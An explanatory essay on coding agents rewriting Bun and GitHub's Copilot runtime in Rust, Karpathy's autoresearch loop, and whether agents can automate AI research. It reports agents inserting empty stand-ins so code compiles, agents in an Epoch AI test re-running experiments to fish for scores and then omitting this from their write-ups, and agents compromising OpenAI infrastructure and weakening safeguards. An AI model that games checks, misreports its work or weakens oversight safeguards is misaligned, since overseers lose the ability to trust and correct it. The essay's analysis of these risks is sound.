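Agents are especially good at translating a working program into another programming language, because the old program defines the correct behavior. One example is Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The job cost about $165,000 at list prices. He thinks it would have taken three engineers about a year by hand.

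Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One agent translated a file, two others looked for mistakes in the translation, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the first agent's reasoning. After translating every file into Rust, the agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. Bun's test suite, which makes over a million checks, is written in TypeScript, so Sumner could run it unchanged on the Rust version. Willison (2026) called the rewrite "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

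Sumner was busy throughout. Before the translation began, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should look in Rust, and he read over the resulting guide. He tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, the agents began undoing each other's work, and he had to change their instructions. Later he asked them to get the code to compile, which they did partly by putting empty stand-ins in place of functions that had errors. The stand-ins compiled but were useless. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it.

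He also read much of the Rust alongside the original Zig, made sure the tests were really running, and decided when to merge. Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one, an agent used a value of 64 where the old program used 2,048, and noted in a comment that it was a placeholder. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit. The fault resembles the missing password check, except that more than a million automated checks had also failed to catch it. But the new version fixes 128 bugs from the old one, and hardly anyone noticed when Claude Code switched to it in June.

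GitHub took longer to rewrite the software that runs its Copilot agent. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the Microsoft engineer Stephen Toub led the translation from TypeScript into more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub estimated that the project cost around $120,000 for the AI and took roughly three weeks of his time, and that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. The team replaced one component at a time and put out 135 releases during the rewrite, which limited the damage a bad translation could do. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took 128 pull requests over about 14.5 weeks, with automated tests and human review.

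GitHub advertised this as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026) considers that true only in a narrow sense in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, because teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other software. But no human read all 800,000 lines, and the parts nobody read are vibe-coded in the strict sense. As with nanochat's tokenizer, though, there was an older version to check them against.

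Most programming has no old version to copy. Engineer's Codex points out that new software often has no test for how a screen should feel or whether a feature should exist, so people find out by trying things.

Code can be harder to verify than to write, even when it is a rewrite of an existing program. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes a rewrite of the service through which customers' programs reach Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. Passing the tests was not enough, because customers' programs often depend on quirks of a live service that no test covers. The engineers therefore checked the new service against the old one, and teams of agents tracked down and fixed the differences.

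### Copying and judgement

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was unimpressed by LunchBox Buddy, Roose's app for suggesting school lunches. Marcus said in 2025 that the model had presumably trained on existing code for similar tasks, and that Roose was therefore excited about reproduction, not originality.

The two rewrites can't refute this, because a translation is supposed to reproduce the original. Some of the reviewing agents' work on Bun is stronger evidence against it. One agent noticed that the new code gave a library some memory to use later and then freed it immediately, which could crash the program. Programmers have made this sort of mistake for decades, and the model had surely seen examples, but human reviewers also rely on familiar patterns. The agent still had to find this mistake in code that another agent had just written.

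A program doesn't have to be original to be useful. Roose had no lunch app until the model made him one, and companies pay programmers to build many sign-in pages and payment forms that are much like existing ones. Marcus's objection is stronger for unusual programs such as nanochat. Karpathy found coding agents unhelpful on that project in October 2025.

Others object that somebody still has to decide what software should do and judge whether it does. The rewrites support this, since Sumner chose the new language, chose to translate the program rather than redesign it, and decided what would count as finished. When an agent built MenuGen's payments, a person still had to realise that one customer might have two email addresses.

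But agents have begun to take over some of this work. Since the rewrite, a fuzzer has been continuously testing the parts of Bun that read code and data files. When it finds a bug, it passes the bug to Claude, which reproduces it and proposes a fix for a person to review. This had led to about 15 pull requests by July. Nobody has to specify these tasks, because a crash is enough to show that something is wrong. People still have to decide what users need and which risks are acceptable, and a model can learn those decisions from a test suite only if someone has already included them in it.

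### Whether cheaper software means more programmers

Programmers could still have plenty of work if people wanted much more software. In June 2026, reacting to Claude Fable 5, Karpathy wrote that he felt his "own demand for software growing substantially". He now wanted dashboards, apps for a single use and test suites ten times as large. He cited the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. However, Karpathy is not a typical customer, and he had joined Anthropic the month before.

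The rewrites are better evidence that cheaper programming creates new work. Sumner says that without AI he would have left Bun in Zig and kept fixing its bugs one at a time. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. In both cases AI did work that would otherwise not have been done, so it didn't take that work from anyone. Engineer's Codex expects that companies will also fix small annoyances they now never get round to, once an engineer can clear 10 or 20 of them in a week.

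More demand for software doesn't necessarily mean more demand for programmers. If agents cut the human time needed for each program by 90%, demand for software would have to grow tenfold to keep programmers' total hours the same. People like Roose will also make some of that software themselves, without hiring a programmer. And some programs may become unnecessary. After building MenuGen, Karpathy saw that he could give Google's Gemini a photo of a menu and ask it to add pictures of the dishes, and he concluded that his app shouldn't exist.

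## From automated programming to automated AI research

A better model made Karpathy's menu app pointless, and some people expect coding agents to start building better models themselves. They argue that agents can program and that AI research consists largely of programming and running experiments, so agents can do AI research. They expect this to lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of agents makes discoveries that improve the next generation's ability to do research, so progress speeds up.

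The best-known version of the argument is AI 2027, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company's agents become better programmers than any human early in 2027 and then take over the company's AI research. By the end of the year, the company has AI that far exceeds human ability at almost everything. Patel put this reasoning to Karpathy in October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that people see Claude Code build whole applications and imagine "a thousand of you or a million of you in parallel" inside an AI company, all finding small improvements to its models.

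### Trouble with nanochat

Karpathy had just spent over a month writing nanochat, and he found agents "not net useful" for the work, even though he could clean up their code. The program trains a model on eight GPUs, which have to combine their results after each step. Programmers usually leave this to a standard tool, but Karpathy had written his own routine, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard tool. They also added safeguards he didn't need and used outdated functions.

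He agreed with Patel that this was one reason he expected slower progress than others did. Agents were weak at code that nobody had written before, which AI companies need to build new models. He guessed that it would take about a decade to make an agent that could work like an employee or an intern.

The example doesn't quite support the conclusion. Patel suggested that the techniques in nanochat were already in published papers, and Karpathy answered that the models had learned them but couldn't fit them into his program. The agents had failed to work with an unusual arrangement of known techniques, and nobody had asked them to discover anything. The agents also dated from October 2025, two months before an improvement changed Karpathy's mind about agents in general.

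Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that ten years is not much time. He argued that obstacles may slow progress, but gradual change leads to the same outcome as sudden change, and the extra years help only if people use them well. Karpathy also expected economic growth to stay at about 2% a year, as it has for two and a half centuries, even with very capable AI. Mowshowitz considered this indefensible because he thought Karpathy was partly denying that AI would be so capable and partly ignoring the consequences if it were. But Mowshowitz thought that even the AI 2027 group had by then moved its expectations to about 2029.

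### Autoresearch

In March 2026, five months after the interview, Karpathy released autoresearch, in which a coding agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. According to VibeCodeHQ, autoresearch is nanochat's training code cut down to about 630 lines that run on one GPU.

The agent may edit the file that contains the model's design and training procedure, but not the file that prepares the data and measures the result. A third file contains Karpathy's instructions in plain English. The agent makes a change, such as adjusting the model more strongly after each batch of text, and trains the model for five minutes. It then measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change and builds on it in the next experiment; otherwise it discards the change and tries another. The time limit prevents the agent from improving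 the score simply by training for longer.

Kahn's *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026) reports that an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model. The time this model needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026).

The published program would not produce 700 experiments in two days. Consecutive five-minute runs would give only 576, even with no pauses, and another user's agent managed 118 in a little over 12 hours, or about 470 in two days at that rate. According to Latent Space, Karpathy ran the loop on nanochat itself, using a 12-layer version of the model, before moving the changes to a 24-layer one, which may explain the difference. Neither account gives the length of each run or the number of GPUs, but shorter runs, or several at once,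 would explain the total.

This doesn't affect the 11%, which Karpathy measured separately on the larger model. That measurement matters because anyone who tries 700 changes and keeps the ones that raise a score will probably keep a few that raised it by luck, and those would be unlikely to help a second model.

Critics said Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, the automated tuning that Google, Microsoft and others had used for years. AutoML also runs many experiments and keeps what scores best, but it tends to choose changes at random or by imitating evolution. Karpathy replied that one branch of AutoML, which searches for better model designs, was "totally useless by comparison". His agent was an LLM that could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up online.

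He is right that this method is more flexible. However, many of the improvements Latent Space lists adjust things like the model's starting values and the settings of its training procedure, which older tuning systems can also search. Showing how much of the 11% required an LLM would take a trial giving both methods equal computing power.

The result also doesn't contradict what Karpathy said in October. At that time he wanted agents to help write an unusual program to his taste, and no automatic score could measure whether they had succeeded. In March the program already existed, and the agent only had to improve a number. Willison (2026) describes a similar success at Shopify. Its chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a variant of autoresearch to make the company's Liquid software 53% faster on benchmarks after about 120 experiments. Willison thinks this would have been impossible without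 Liquid's 974 existing tests.

Kahn points out that autoresearch was not recursive self-improvement, because the agent was improving a different and much smaller model. Even if nanochat trained in half the time, the agent would be no smarter. For the process to be recursive, a company would have to use such discoveries to train the agent's successor. Karpathy expects every leading AI company to do this by having many agents tune small models and then testing the best ideas on larger ones. He admitted that a leading company's training code is far more complex than his 630 lines, but called the remaining work "just engineering".

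OpenAI came a little closer in July 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol, given a brief prompt, chose the training settings and GPUs and ran the script for Luna's post-training, which refines a model after it has learned from a large amount of text. But Luna is the weaker model, so this didn't produce a better Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

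### Research tasks and research questions

Autoresearch gives the agent a program, a goal and a score. Researchers often have to find these themselves, and later evidence from 2026 shows how much this difference matters.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI's November report on how its own researchers use agents, measured everyday work. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether agents could invent a training method. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the answers.

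| Source | What the agents had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EconoTimes, on OpenAI | Tasks that would take a person two to four hours | 46% completed unaided in October, 23% in March |
| EconoTimes, on OpenAI | Tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | 35% completed unaided in October, 13% in March |
| Owen and Bye, for Epoch AI | Invent a training method to match a recent human one they had never seen | GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain; Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement |
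| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer the research questions of two unpublished papers | All the engineering done, no substantial progress on the questions |

These results are compatible. At OpenAI, a researcher had already decided that a task was worth doing and could hand it to an agent, whereas in the other two tests the agents had to work out what to try. Agents can evidently do a lot of the programming in AI research, but the research itself is harder for them.

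OpenAI's agents are uneven even at programming. They succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs for problems but only 25% of attempts to write code for running finished models and serving them to users. The company also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The success rate would rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers have learned which tasks to keep for themselves, but the figures would understate the improvement if researchers now delegate harder tasks.

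Epoch AI gave each agent 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access to match a human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5 found nothing useful. Sol's method looked promising at first, with 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied older techniques.

Both agents then made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, so even a useless method could score well. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. A person therefore had to check everything, which uses up some of the time automation was supposed to save.

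Newer models probably had the human method in their training data but still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. This suggests that agents still have difficulty carrying out an idea even when they don't have to come up with it.

The standard was demanding, though, because the human method was a published success, and many ideas that human researchers try would also fall short of it. Epoch AI tested only one such method. Kirgis and colleagues used two papers, and the authors who graded the work presumably knew an AI had done it. Their agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power, which is generous for an agent but not necessarily for a research project.

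Models have also improved since then. In November, METR described the abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that on Epoch AI's own work tasks, neither of these newest models met the standard the organization would expect of an employee.

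OpenAI's figures need more caution than the other two sets because the company sells the agents it is assessing, and investors like to hear that research is speeding up. In the October 2025 interview, Karpathy wondered whether the industry was exaggerating what agents could do to raise money. However, OpenAI probably would have left out the 25% figure if it had written the report only to impress.

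Karpathy now has a similar interest. Axios reported that he joined Anthropic in May 2026 to help launch a team that uses Claude to speed up research on Claude's main training runs. Roytburg (2026) connects the job directly to autoresearch in *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of ‘vibe coding’*. His move shows that Anthropic takes the idea seriously, but it isn't independent evidence that the idea works.

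### How much faster research could go

As with programming, the work that agents can't do limits the speed-up. If agents did half of the research instantly, the research as a whole would go at most twice as fast, and if they did 90% of it instantly, at most ten times as fast.

The AI 2027 scenario allows for bottlenecks outside programming. In it, a huge workforce of superhuman AI programmers makes an AI company's algorithmic progress only about four times as fast, because other parts of the research hold it back. The intelligence explosion comes later, when AI takes over those parts as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) likewise predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

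Computing power is another limit. An agent can think of a hundred experiments in a few minutes, but each needs GPUs. OpenAI experienced some of this scarcity in August, when new security rules restricted work on its Astra model. The GPUs devoted to experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, but researchers offset about 85% of the drop by using the freed GPUs for other models. Experiments on small models, as in autoresearch, need less computing power, but somebody still has to check that the improvements work on a large one.

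People also have to judge results. In the six months before September, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was only a tiny part of the agents' output.

A score can't always replace that judgement. Willison describes how Dan Woods used a variant of autoresearch to run a very large model on a laptop. Claude ran 90 experiments and stored much of the model in a compressed, less precise form. It claimed that this made no noticeable difference to output quality, but Woods later found that the compressed model could no longer use tools properly and had to go back to a more precise version.

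A pilot study provides some direct evidence that a newer AI model can speed up work that has a clear score. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The study compared two AI models on one task, and its result can't be applied to a whole research programme, where people also have to choose the task.

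For progress to keep accelerating, autoresearch also has to keep producing gains. Karpathy's 11% saving made training about 1.12 times as fast. If every later round produced an equal gain, six rounds would double the speed. If each round produced only half the gain of the one before, the total speedup would stay below 1.3 times, however many rounds he ran. One result can't show which pattern is more accurate, though the easiest improvements usually come first.

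Karpathy told Patel that he saw recursive self-improvement as a continuation of a much older process. Compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for the machine, and better code editors had also sped up the people who built the next tools. Patel pointed out that these had not led to an explosion. But people still had to do the rest of the work, which limited the pace of progress. The comparison would no longer be reassuring if agents could also choose the questions and judge the answers.

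### Whether people would still understand the systems

Some AI researchers already work much as Karpathy described in his vibe coding post. Latent Space quotes Yi Tay, who said in December 2025 that when a training job failed, he often pasted the bug into an AI tool, accepted the fix and restarted the job, which he called "vibe training". He had checked the fixes at first, then decided that the model might be a better programmer than he was.

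An unnoticed fault in training could change how a widely used model behaves, whereas a bug in a weekend project affects hardly anyone. In Karpathy's plan for the leading companies, "humans (optionally) contribute on the edges". If agents also chose the experiments and wrote up the results, people might end up responsible for systems they no longer understood.

In its September report, OpenAI expresses a closely related worry and admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Safety research may not keep pace, and more capable systems can be harder to monitor. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A company has little commercial reason to say this about its own product,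 although warnings can also make a product sound powerful.

In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and paused part of its training while it tightened security. In October, it reported that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

The company's main argument for continuing is that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research. Agents could run more safety tests than people can, but Epoch AI's agents gave misleading accounts of their own experiments, and people would need a way to catch agents doing the same with safety tests. The checks that worked for Bun would help less here, because a new model is supposed to behave differently from the old one, and someone has to decide which differences are improvements.
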